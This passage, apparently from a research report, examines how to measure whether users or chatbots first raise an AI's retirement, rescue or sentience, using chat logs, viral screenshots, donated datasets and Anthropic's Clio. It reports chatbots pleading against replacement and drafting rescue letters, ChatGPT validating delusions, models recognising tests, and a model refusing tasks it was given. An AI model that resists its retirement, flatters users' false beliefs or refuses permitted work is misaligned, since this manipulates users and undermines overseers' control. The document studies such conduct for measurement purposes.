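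Missing memories and custom instructions cause a similar problem. If the user can't supply them, the result applies only to the visible conversation.

Generating a single reply also leaves out what the user would have done next. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. That may not hold for themes that build up gradually. If 3% of first replies contain a hint, almost none of those conversations or most of them could lead to a petition, depending on how users respond.

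Finally, an edited prefix may no longer look like a real conversation. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell real chats from tests, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and about 99–100% of conventional tests. Prefixes from real chats therefore seem unlikely to look like tests, but careless editing can change that. The software Moore and colleagues used to remove names from their logs sometimes inserted full names with professional titles into casual chats, and they warn that a model might recognise these as signs of a test.

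If an investigator deletes a user's question but leaves the chatbot's answer, the conversation has a similar oddity, and the model may respond to that rather than to the question's absence. Replacing the question with a message of similar length and tone usually works better. A colleague who hasn't seen the original can then read both versions, and if they can easily tell which one was edited, the edit needs more work.

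## What do shared screenshots and viral transcripts leave out?

Most people who argue about whether chatbots campaign for their own survival have seen only screenshots, never a full chat log. Before a screenshot reaches them, a user has noticed a reply, cropped it and posted it, strangers have shared it, and perhaps a journalist has quoted it. Each of these steps favours some conversations over others, so a collection of genuine screenshots can still give a false idea of whether the user or the chatbot usually raises the subject first.

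### How a chat becomes a famous screenshot

The selection begins with who is talking. People who chat for hours every day produce far more material than people who want one recipe.

The user then has to find something striking. Someone who asks a chatbot about soup and gets a plea for help will probably take a screenshot, while someone who asks whether it fears deletion half expects the answer. People then post what suits their audience, such as a funny or eerie reply for strangers or a moving one for fellow campaigners. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chats from public links, warns that people probably share the chats they consider appropriate or valuable.

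Most posts reach few people. Half of the #keep4o posts that Lai collected had about 440 views or fewer, but the average was nearly 1,200 because a few spread much further. Journalists then look for a clear story and a person willing to talk, and one story leads them to others like it. Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* describes how a Wall Street Journal reporter's coverage of one case led to a tip about another.

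In an invented example, 101,000 conversations include talk of saving a chatbot from retirement. The chatbot raised the subject in 1,000 of them and the user in 100,000.

| Stage | Chatbot raised it first | User raised it first | Chatbot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation happens | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| The user takes a screenshot | 400 | 4,000 | 9% |
| The user posts it | 200 | 1,000 | 17% |
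| It spreads widely | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| A journalist quotes it | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Newspaper readers would see the chatbot raise the subject first in four out of five cases, although it did so in only one in a hundred of all such cases. If the service hosted 100 million conversations over the same period, the chatbot raised its own rescue in one in 100,000 of them.

The general formula is

share seen = p × r / (p × r + 1 − p)

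where p is the true share of these conversations in which the chatbot went first, and r is how many times likelier such a conversation is to get through than one in which the user went first. The value of r for the whole process is the product of the values for each stage. Here they are 10, 2, 10 and 2, which multiply to 400. No single stage favours the chatbot's pleas by more than a factor of ten.

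Nobody seems to have measured how much more likely people are to quote a conversation when the chatbot raised the topic first, so readers can't use real screenshots to work out how often that happens. If the chatbot goes first in 80% of quoted transcripts, the true share is also 80% if both kinds of conversation are equally likely to be quoted, but only about 1% if chatbot-first conversations are 400 times more likely to be quoted.

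### When users keep a chat private

Selective sharing can also make conversations about shutdown look rarer than they are. If a chatbot begs not to be replaced after months of intimate conversation, the user may be too embarrassed to show anyone.

Suppose the chatbot was first to raise the idea of its rescue in 1,000 conversations, and the user was first in another 1,000. Users post 10 of the chats where the chatbot went first and 50 of the chats where they did. They post fewer of the former because most are intimate. The chatbot then went first in 10 of the 60 posted chats, or 17%, although the true share is 50%. The posted share was also 17% in the earlier example, where the true share was 1%.

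Some evidence suggests that people hold back personal material when they can review it. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people answered a chatbot's questions on a sensitive topic. They tended to overshare, but those who could revise the transcript with an AI tool's help disclosed less information that could identify them.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their logs from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, with participants who declined. Single people and longer-term users were more likely to donate. People who used the service mainly for companionship were about as likely to donate as other participants, which is evidence against the idea that they hide their chats, though the estimate is imprecise. Donors could remove sensitive passages first, and giving a file to researchers exposes them much less than posting it on Reddit.

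Both biases may operate at once. Users might post a chatbot's plea if it interrupted a recipe, but keep it private if they considered the chatbot a partner.

### Cropping out the beginning

Cropping removes messages, so it can change who appears to have started even when the conversation itself is typical.

In another invented chat, a user asks for five birthday quiz questions. The chatbot writes them and adds that its replacement may write the next quiz. The user asks, "Are they getting rid of you?" and the chatbot says yes, in March. The user then asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the chatbot answers, "1889. Please ask them to keep me."

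A screenshot of a chat's last two messages shows a chatbot begging for its life in reply to a trivia question. In one of the two messages before those, the user seems to bring up the subject of retirement. In the full chat, the chatbot mentioned its replacement first, the user asked about it, and the chatbot later asked for rescue. A campaigner and a critic could each post a genuine screenshot that misleads people about who raised the subject first.

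People who share chats usually crop to the most dramatic reply and leave out the opening turns, which show whether the user or the chatbot raised the subject first. The problem is worse in long chats, where claims of sentience are more common, because a phone screenshot can't include an opening that is 200 messages further up.

In *OpenAI Says It's Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users*, Tangermann describes a screenshot that spread on Reddit in September 2024 and seemed to show ChatGPT starting a conversation. The first visible message was from ChatGPT: "How was your first week at high school?" When the user asked whether it had messaged first, ChatGPT replied, "Yes, I did!"

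Some publications checked the log on ChatGPT's website and declared the exchange authentic. But the developer Benjamin de Kraker showed that a user could produce a very similar log by writing custom instructions and then deleting their first message. OpenAI said instead that a user's message had failed to send properly and appeared blank, and that ChatGPT had responded with either a generic reply or something from its memory.

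According to OpenAI, the user went first by sending an empty message, and the subject of school may have come from an earlier chat. ChatGPT's agreeable "Yes, I did!" doesn't prove that it started the conversation.

### Edited, invented and regenerated replies

Faking a chat screenshot is easy because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before capturing it. The technology site MakeUseOf showed a real and a fake ChatGPT screenshot side by side, and pointed out that a striking image can attract a lot of clicks. Some fakes begin as jokes. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) cites a satirical tweet in the name of Southwest Airlines that went viral in July 2024, and warns that people who later share such images may not realise they are fabricated.

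Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents (programs that can act without step-by-step instructions), opened in January 2026. The agents appeared to debate their own consciousness and plead for "bot welfare". Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, shared screenshots of a post calling for spaces where humans couldn't watch. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a human posing as a bot had written the post.

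Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. The researcher traced two to people marketing messaging apps for AI and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to trace viral themes on Moltbook to their first posts. Agents there wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so Li took regular gaps between posts as a sign that an agent was acting alone and irregular gaps as a sign of human prompting. About 15% of the accounts with enough posts to assess were regular and 55% were irregular. None of the six themes Li traced, including consciousness, began with a clearly regular account.

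This is weaker evidence of human authorship than it sounds. Li could classify only four of the six first authors by their timing. If 15% of accounts are regular, four accounts picked at random will all fall outside that group about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). An irregular account may also have written its post about consciousness without human help. Li's method is still useful because a screenshot contains no information about timing.

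A user can also press the regenerate button until a dramatic reply appears, without faking anything. If a plea turns up in 2% of replies, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The user then posts the plea and leaves out the dull replies, which a full export would show.

The same thing can happen without anyone cheating. If 1,000 people each try the same prompt once, and it produces the plea 2% of the time, about 20 of them will get it, and those 20 have the most reason to post.

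### What the #keep4o posts reveal

Researchers can avoid hand-picked examples by collecting every post under a hashtag. Lai did this for a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. The study covers 1,482 English-language posts made on X by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025, the days around GPT-4o's first removal.

Two researchers read every post and applied ten codes, such as treating the chatbot as a companion or relying on it to get work done. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model, 13% expressed practical dependence on it, and 6% expressed both. The 27% must exclude the most common code, treating the chatbot as more than a tool, which alone applied to 33% of posts, so a broader definition of attachment would give a higher figure. The researchers' average agreement was 0.93 by Gwet's AC1 but only about 0.51 by kappa, largely because several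 codes were rare.

These are shares of posts, not people. The ten most active accounts wrote 416 posts, or 28% of the total, while 208 accounts posted just once. Those ten accounts could in principle have written all 402 posts about attachment, although that is very unlikely.

Lai also measured "rights-based" protest, meaning protest about users' rights, using keywords such as "choice" and "consent". Such language appeared in 16 of the 31 posts that described the change in terms like "forced", compared with about 15% of the rest. These figures are not evidence of support for AI rights.

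Posts like these are good evidence of the motives people state in public, but they don't show who began the private conversation. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Readers learn that the user thought Rui depended on GPT-4o, but not whether the user or Rui chose the name, or which of them first talked about losing the other. More than 80% of the posts had no image, so they didn't include a screenshot of a chat.

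A post's audience also affects what it leaves out. About 40% of the posts were replies, and more than a third of those went to Sam Altman. Lai warns that people may exaggerate grief or outrage for effect. Someone describing their loss to change Altman's mind has little reason to mention that the chatbot suggested writing to him, if it did.

The #Keep4o campaign analysed 61,846 posts on X for a case file asking OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users (#Keep4o Community, 2026). It reports a clear main theme in 41,085 posts, of which 44% concerned the company's power and decisions and 38% concerned the model's value and what it was like to use. The campaign describes the larger group as "not personal attachment, but institutional accountability".

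The same file gives "trusted relationship" as the most common reason for keeping the model (4,951 posts, or 36% of those that gave a reason). Both findings can be true, since people who miss a companion may also want the company to answer for its decision. But an organisation trying to persuade OpenAI chose which one to emphasise. The percentages also leave out most posts, because only about 14,000 of the 61,846 gave a reason. "Trusted relationship" accounts for 8% of the total.

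The campaign's timeline puts the movement's start in September 2025, weeks after Lai's posts. The mistake is minor, but it is a good reason to check the file's other claims. Wu's paper covers the same number of posts over the same months, so the two analyses probably use the same data and don't independently confirm each other. Wu explains the method in more detail and acknowledges that posts deleted before collection are missing. If some campaigners later felt that a chatbot had manipulated them and deleted their posts, neither count would include those posts.

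### The Wall Street Journal's 96,000 chats

The Wall Street Journal's August 2025 analysis drew more directly on the conversations themselves. It used 96,000 ChatGPT chats that people had shared online since May 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *After a 5-Hour Chat with ChatGPT*. A Journal reporter had heard that a huge number of such logs might be publicly indexed, and a colleague who specialised in data found and collected them.

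In one of the dozens of delusional chats the Journal found, ChatGPT predicted that the Antichrist would bring financial ruin within two months. In another, which lasted nearly five hours, a petrol station worker discussed a new theory of physics called "The Orion Equation". When the worker wanted to stop because they felt they were going crazy, ChatGPT reassured them that great ideas had come from people outside universities.

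Later accounts disagree about what came from the user and what came from ChatGPT. Landymore, in *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis About Antichrist, Aliens*, writes that ChatGPT helped to invent the Orion Equation, while Asia Business Daily credits the user alone. Landymore also reports that ChatGPT called itself a "Starseed" from Lyra, while Asia Business Daily reports that the user claimed to be an alien spirit from there. Readers of these summaries can't tell whether the user or ChatGPT claimed to be an alien, let alone which of the two brought up aliens first.

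If "dozens" means 48, then one chat in 2,000 was delusional. That rate would apply only to the chats that people made public and the reporters identified, not to all ChatGPT users, although Landymore calls the collection a "random assortment".

The true rate could be higher or lower. Users who think they have made a great discovery want others to see it, while those who later regret a delusion may not. One person can also share many chats. Dividing by the number of ChatGPT users wouldn't help, because the reporters never had access to most of their conversations.

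Etienne Brisson, who founded a support group called the Human Line Project, told the Journal that the group was hearing of almost one case a day. That figure depends partly on how many people have heard of it, and newspaper coverage increases that number.

### What a shared transcript can establish

A genuine and complete transcript can prove that a behaviour occurs. If a company says its chatbot never asks users to save it, one such transcript of the chatbot doing so can refute the claim, however it became famous. Transcripts from several people who don't know each other are better evidence because they make a one-off glitch less likely, provided those people didn't all paste in the same prompt.

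Shared chats are also a good source of hypotheses. Asia Business Daily reported that the delusional replies were especially pronounced in unusually long conversations. Selection alone could produce that pattern, but Moore, Mock and colleagues later tested it by lengthening the excerpts in *DelusionEval*.

An investigator can also test a viral plea by resampling the chatbot's replies, if the user provides the whole chat. With only a cropped screenshot, the investigator would have to guess the opening turns.

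## Which conversation logs can outside researchers study?

Researchers outside the AI companies can download millions of real chatbot conversations. Nearly all are short, and most of the people in them appear only once. A few collections include months of conversations from each person, but they cover far fewer people, and most of the researchers who hold them keep the text private.

The best-known public collection is WildChat, which Sheahan and Carroll used to test OpenAI's models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released the first edition in *WildChat*, and a later edition, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains conversations from websites where people try out language models. *ShareChat* collects publicly shared chats, using links from the Internet Archive. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) released ten people's chat histories with a companion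 app.

Other researchers have asked people to donate their chats. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people for *Bowling with ChatGPT* and named the dataset InVivoGPT. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 1,252 histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT*. The 19 logs in the delusion studies also came from donors.

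In the table, an exchange is one user message and the chatbot's reply.

| Collection | How collected | Dates | Size | Models | Typical length | Can researchers link one user's chats? | Hidden context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free access in return for consent | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1.04 million chats | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Mean 2.5 exchanges | Roughly, by scrambled internet address | No user accounts; system prompt not listed |
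| WildChat-4.8M | Same | March 2023 to July 2025 | 4.7 million chats | GPT models | Mean 1.7 exchanges | Same | Same |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Model-testing websites | April to August 2023 | 1 million chats | 25 models | Mean 2.0 exchanges | No | Not listed |
| ShareChat | Public links | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 chats | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude | Median 2 exchanges, mean 4.6 | Perplexity only | Not listed |
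| RealCompanion | Companion app's records, with consent | Up to 120 days per person | 10 people, 27,218 messages | One companion app | 115 to 12,627 messages per person | Yes | Not listed |
| InVivoGPT | Paid donation of account exports | December 2022 to January 2026 | 300 people, 138,231 chats | ChatGPT | Mean 6.0 exchanges | Yes | Partly, including saved memories |
| Four-country exports | Paid donation of account exports | December 2022 to February 2026 | 1,252 people, 202,590 chats | ChatGPT | Median 60 chats per person | Yes | Whatever the export contained |
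| Stanford logs | Donation by people who reported harm | Collected September 2025 to January 2026 | 19 people, 4,761 chats | Mostly GPT-4o | Median 14 messages per chat | Yes | Uncertain |

### Why a low count in WildChat means little

About 41% of the original WildChat conversations have more than one exchange, and only 3.7% have more than ten. Most of the chats that Sheahan and Carroll replayed were similarly short. Someone who has grown attached to a chatbot over several months is unlikely to appear in such data.

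Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of the 2.6 million users in WildChat-4.8M had just one conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and some of those may be offices or households sharing an internet address.

If only long-term users like these talk about rescuing the chatbot, and one in 50 of them has one such conversation, a search of WildChat-4.8M would find about 17 of these conversations out of 4.7 million, or one in 280,000. A reader could easily conclude that the theme almost never comes up, although 2% of long-term users had discussed it.

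WildChat also covers the wrong dates for studying the #keep4o campaign. The original dataset ends just before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the larger edition ends a week before OpenAI first withdrew the model.

WildChat's users are unusual too. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the data, warns that they were mostly developers or others connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations they would avoid on a service that requires registration. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat-4.8M with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot, whose chats Microsoft can't release. WildChat use most resembled that of the heaviest Copilot users. WildChat also contained large bursts of near-identical prompts, apparently from people using the free service to process text automatically.

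*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. If a visitor asks five models whether they fear being switched off, the logs contain five conversations in which the user raised shutdown first, but none of them reflects attachment to a chatbot. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses WildChat instead, partly because LMSYS-Chat-1M has so little information about users.

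### Longer chats in public and donated collections

ShareChat's conversations are longer, but people chose to publish them, so they have the same biases that affect screenshots. How researchers collect chats may affect what they find about users' behaviour. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) found that users in English-language conversations questioned or disputed a chatbot's claims in 30.3% of relevant replies in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. The two collections also cover different chatbots, so the method of collection may not explain the whole gap.

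RealCompanion is the closest public match to the relationships in which people worry about losing a chatbot. It records each relationship from the first message, so a coder wouldn't have to guess what came earlier in the app. However, two of its ten users account for 73% of the messages.

Behnam and colleagues also reworded every message to protect participants, while trying to keep its meaning. A coder could still look for the first mention of deletion, but couldn't tell whether the user had borrowed the chatbot's exact words or pasted in a known seed prompt. Rewording might turn a vague hint into an explicit mention, or the reverse.

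*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses a larger set of 553 donated companion chats, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika, another companion app. The transcripts don't include the persona settings, so part of the hidden context is missing. The researchers removed very short transcripts and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, which left 145. Removing role-play makes sense for studying how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, but a study of who raised a topic first would need to keep those chats, because role-play can turn sincere.

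### Recruiting people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues invited people to fill in a survey and upload their logs between September 2025 and January 2026. They advertised through social media, public announcements and word of mouth. They received more logs through the Human Line Project support group, which removed identifying details first. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories.

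The team excluded eight logs that were not in English, logs that were hard to process, such as image files, and logs that showed no sign of delusions. Every remaining log therefore shows some sign of delusions. Many logs also lack part of the person's history.

The project's sample can't show whether users or chatbots usually raise an AI's sentience or rights first. On the recruitment page, SPIRALS, the team asks, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" A campaigner who is grateful to GPT-4o would probably answer no and not take part.

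The resulting bias could be in either direction. People who feel a chatbot misled them may be more likely to volunteer, which would overstate how often the chatbot raised the topic first. But people who bring unusual beliefs to a chatbot may also be more likely to come to harm, which would overstate how often the user did. Recruiting more people through the same support group wouldn't correct either bias.

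### Account exports from ordinary users

Karnam and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants needed at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. They used their legal right to get a copy of their data, then received $5 for donating their conversations and $2 for completing a survey. They could earn more by also donating uploaded files and other records.

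InVivoGPT is much better suited than WildChat to deciding whether the user or the chatbot first raised a topic. Its participants had used ChatGPT for an average of 714 days, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* uses saved memories from some of their exports.

In the same data, users followed a direction that ChatGPT had proposed in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored its suggestion in another 24.6%. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period. These rates from ordinary conversations could serve as a baseline for judging a chatbot's suggestions about its own retirement. Karnam and colleagues didn't report first mentions of shutdown or AI rights.

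Outside researchers can't check the chat histories themselves, because Karnam and colleagues have promised not to share them and to delete them within three years of finishing the project. Outsiders would have to ask the team to apply the codes for them.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella promise controlled academic access to the conversations they collected, with identifying details removed. They noticed that a few users named the assistant or referred to earlier sessions, which makes this the most promising existing collection for an outside team. The participants were paid online workers from Clickworker, and two-thirds were men, so they don't represent chatbot users in their countries.

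Donors also differ from people who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, people who used Character.AI more intensively were less likely to donate their logs, as were those with higher well-being. The researchers used survey answers from both groups to adjust their results, but this can account only for differences that the survey measured.

### The 20 million chats in the copyright case

The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI over its use of their work. The news organisations first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, about 0.5% of those it had preserved, then tried to hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. A judge confirmed on 5 January 2026 that OpenAI had to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*).

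The dispute over the logs continued in July, when the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking an order to preserve evidence and opposed penalties that could stop it from relying on the sample. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

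Researchers are unlikely to get these logs, because a protective order covers them and such orders normally restrict the use of evidence to the lawsuit. The court would have to change the order, and the users never agreed to take part in research. Some statistics from the logs are more likely to appear in public court filings, but the parties in a copyright case have no obvious reason to count pleas for rescue.

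The sample would also be less useful than its size suggests, because a theme in one conversation may have begun in another. Each log is a complete conversation, according to the French article *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance*. But if OpenAI drew the sample at random, each preserved conversation had only a one in 200 chance of selection. A researcher who found a chatbot begging for rescue would then almost never have the earlier chat in which the user or the chatbot first raised the idea, even if the logs identified which chats came from the same person.

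### What a representative study would need

A representative study needs a sampling frame, which is a list of chatbot users who each have a known chance of being selected. A developer's list of accounts would work for one service. Without such a list, researchers could start with a random sample of the population and ask who uses chatbots. The invitation should describe a study of everyday chatbot use and not mention harm or AI rights, since mentioning either would attract people who have such experiences to report.

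Participants would have to donate whole histories from every service they use. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues collected donated ChatGPT chats but not chats from other AI services, though 76.5% of donors used another service more than once a month. Whole histories matter because a remark can originate much earlier. In RealCompanion, only 3.4% of users' messages depended on something outside the current thread, but for those, the earlier message was typically more than 2,000 messages back.

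The researchers would also need participants' custom instructions, memories and persona settings, with consent for each. Participants should be able to remove a conversation, leaving a marker in its place so that coders know there is a gap. The analysis should count each person once per theme, or a few heavy users could skew the result.

The hardest requirement to meet is having enough users. Nobody knows what share of users have ever had a conversation about rescuing the AI, but suppose it is one in 500. A study of 1,500 users would then have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − (499/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. One such user would not be enough to show whether the user or the chatbot usually raises the subject first.

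With 100 such people, researchers could estimate how often the chatbot raised the topic first to within about 10 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.098). Finding 100 would take about 100 × 500 = 50,000 complete histories. Karnam and colleagues paid $7 for a survey and conversations, and at that rate the payments alone would total $350,000.

Most people invited to donate their chat histories won't. The histories that Sehgal and colleagues used came from 767 of 2,884 eligible weekly ChatGPT users, or 27%. At that rate, researchers would have to invite about 188,000 users to get 50,000 histories. Prolific has only about 168,000 active participants in the United States, Britain and Canada combined, and not all of them use ChatGPT.

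A short screening survey could reduce the number of chat histories needed. Researchers would ask all 188,000 users whether a chatbot conversation had ever touched on the AI's shutdown, feelings or rights. If 4% said yes, the team could invite those 7,500 people and a random 4,000 of the rest, and expect about 3,000 donations. The random group is necessary because people forget conversations or may not count a passing remark. But each donor in that group would represent about 170 people, so a single conversation missed by the survey could change the result considerably.

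A cheaper first step would be to search the histories researchers already have. InVivoGPT, the four-country exports and the histories Sehgal and colleagues used together cover at most 2,319 people. If one user in 500 has discussed rescuing an AI, the histories would include about five such users. If one in 50 has, they would include about 46, enough for a rough estimate of how often the user, rather than the chatbot, raised the subject first among these particular users.

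## What can developers count without reading conversations?

Companies that run chatbots already store far more conversations than 50,000 donated histories would provide, so they don't need to collect donations. Their problem is privacy, because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' plans. Few users would want staff to read these conversations to find remarks about an AI's retirement.

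Aggregate analysis avoids most of this reading. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description, software groups and counts the descriptions, and analysts see only totals and summaries. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. A tool like this could count how often the user or the chatbot is the first to mention shutdown, deprecation, sentience or rescue. None of the studies described below includes such a count.

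### One conversation's path through Clio

In an invented example, Marta runs a bicycle shop in a village of 90 people and asks a chatbot to write a sign about puncture repairs. The chatbot writes it and adds, "I hope the sign lasts longer than I do, since the company retires me in March." Marta asks, "Can anyone stop them?" The chatbot offers to draft a letter to the company and writes it when Marta accepts. The chatbot raised deprecation first, Marta raised rescue first, and the chatbot then escalated to level 3 by proposing action.

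Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. Ordinary software counts the turns, and Marta's chat has six. A model identifies the language and answers questions such as what the conversation is about, with instructions to leave out anything private. For that chat it might write, "The user asked for help with a shop sign and a letter to a company."

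The software then converts each of these sentences into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It starts with a chosen number of central points, assigns every sentence to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

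A model looks at examples from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Marta's chat might end up in "Write complaint letters to companies", next to letters about broken washing machines. If the topic sentence had mentioned the AI's retirement, the chat might have gone into a much smaller group of appeals to keep AI models running.

Clio drops a cluster if it contains too few conversations or too few accounts. If 40 people had chats like Marta's and the minimum were 100 accounts, Clio would drop the cluster about AI retirement. It would also drop a cluster of 500 chats from one campaigner.

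Finally, a model reads the remaining summaries and removes any cluster with private information. Tamkin and colleagues include details that would identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff, so a cluster whose summary mentioned Marta's village bicycle shop would be removed. Clio arranges the clusters that pass in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from business writing and work down to letters of complaint.

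Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good sign that Clio can identify a chat's main topic, but it is no evidence that Clio would detect one remark about retirement in a chat about punctures. The team also audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters, though they don't formally guarantee privacy.

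Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Asking extra questions about each conversation would cost more, but probably not enough to matter to a large developer.

### What Anthropic has counted

Five sets of Clio results come close to the subject. Three are in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4 (*System Card*, 2025), Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026), where Anthropic monitors the emotions that the models appear to express. The fourth comes from a study that counted conversations in which people wanted emotional support or company. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) gives its methods. The fifth is in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for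 conversations that might leave users with distorted beliefs or lead them to act against their own values.

| Study | Conversations | What the model looked for | Share found | Who went first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 250,000 from early testing with real users | Claude showing distress, or extreme happiness | 0.55%, 0.71% | Not recorded |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude.ai chats with existing models | Claude showing negative emotion | 1.7% | Not recorded |
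| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 20,000 from Claude.ai | Claude showing negative emotion | 1.5% | Not recorded |
| Emotional support | 4.46 million | Counselling, coaching, personal advice, companionship, romantic or sexual role-play | 2.9% | Not recorded, though it tracks the user's mood |
| Distorted beliefs | 1.5 million | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Described only for whole clusters |

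The two clusters closest to the four themes are in the Opus 4 results. In one, Claude expressed distress over its identity, its memory limits and the difficulty of "maintaining continuity". This cluster made up 2.24% of the 1,382 distressed conversations, or about 31. In the other, Claude expressed joy while discussing consciousness with users. That cluster made up 3.87% of the 1,787 happy conversations, or about 69.

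Anthropic writes that some of the distress resulted from users "probing" Claude's potential for consciousness, but this doesn't show that the users raised the subject first. The screening covered emotion and its causes, not the turn in which consciousness first came up, and a user may start probing because the chatbot has just said something odd about itself.

Monitoring emotion is also a poor way to find these themes. An emotion monitor would probably classify a chatbot that calmly asks for a petition as neutral. Anthropic found a similar gap when several of its staff reported that Mythos Preview had given up on tasks and refused to continue, even after some back and forth. The emotion monitor had flagged none of these cases.

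In the Claude.ai chats Anthropic analysed for the same card, 97% of the negative conversations involved a failed task and a critical user. The other main clusters covered abusive users, attempts to get round Claude's safety rules, and distressed people who rejected help. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again attributed about 90% of the negative chats to task failure. None of these clusters concerns deletion or retirement, which is mild evidence that Claude seldom expresses distress about them. But Clio might drop small clusters, and a theme found in one chat in 1,000 would appear in only about 20 of the 20,000 chats in the Mythos 5.1 sample.

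The Mythos 5.1 card comes closer to measuring initiative in its automated audits, which put the model through prepared scenarios. Anthropic scores "unprompted" expressions of emotion and "unprompted" feelings about the company or the model's training or deployment. An unprompted fear of retirement seems to belong in the second group. The scores hardly differed between models. Anthropic could try the same wording on real conversations, although a judge that works well on prepared scenarios might do worse on a 300-turn chat.

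According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the welfare assessment in the next card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, contained few surprises. OpenAI's nearest equivalents are the rates from Deployment Simulation, which don't cover who first raised a subject.

The study of emotional support does use the order of messages. In chats with at least six user messages, a model rated the mood of the first three and the last three on a scale from −1 to +1. Users tended to end slightly more positive than they began. The same comparison could show whether talk of AI rights grows during a chat, but not which side raised the subject, because it leaves out the chatbot's messages.

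That study would also have missed Marta, because Anthropic first excluded conversations that were mainly for producing content, such as cover letters or social media posts. A sign and a letter to a company would almost certainly have counted as content.

### How the order of events gets lost

Suppose another user, Joel, opens a chat with "They're retiring my favourite chatbot in March. Help me write to the company, and then I need a sign for my shop." The topic sentence for his chat could be identical to the one for Marta's. A cluster containing both chats would show that people ask for letters and signs, and at best that some of the letters are about an AI. The topic sentence would have left out the chatbot's part in starting Marta's campaign before Clio grouped the chats.

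Sharma and colleagues tried to recover some of this information from the clusters. They first used a small model to screen out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. They summarised and clustered the moderate and severe cases, and Opus 4.5 then read the cluster descriptions and coded what users and the AI typically did.

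For distorted beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found that users most often sought out the distortions and built on them. In most clusters, the problem grew worse over the conversation. One summary describes users who "escalated from initial suspicions" to elaborate stories of persecution while Claude confirmed each step. The researchers conclude that the AI more often validated existing beliefs than invented false information.

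This is the best large-scale evidence that users tend to bring such beliefs with them, but it describes clusters of conversations, not individual ones. The analysis used 132 summaries covering 7,200 conversations, or about 55 each. If the chatbot had introduced the false belief in 15 of the 55 conversations in a cluster, the summary could still accurately describe the typical user as raising it first. If every cluster were like that, a count based on the summaries could put the share of conversations where the chatbot went first at zero, when the true share was 27%.

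The ratings of individual chats are better supported, though the published check on them is lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale, but a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

### A first-mention attribute

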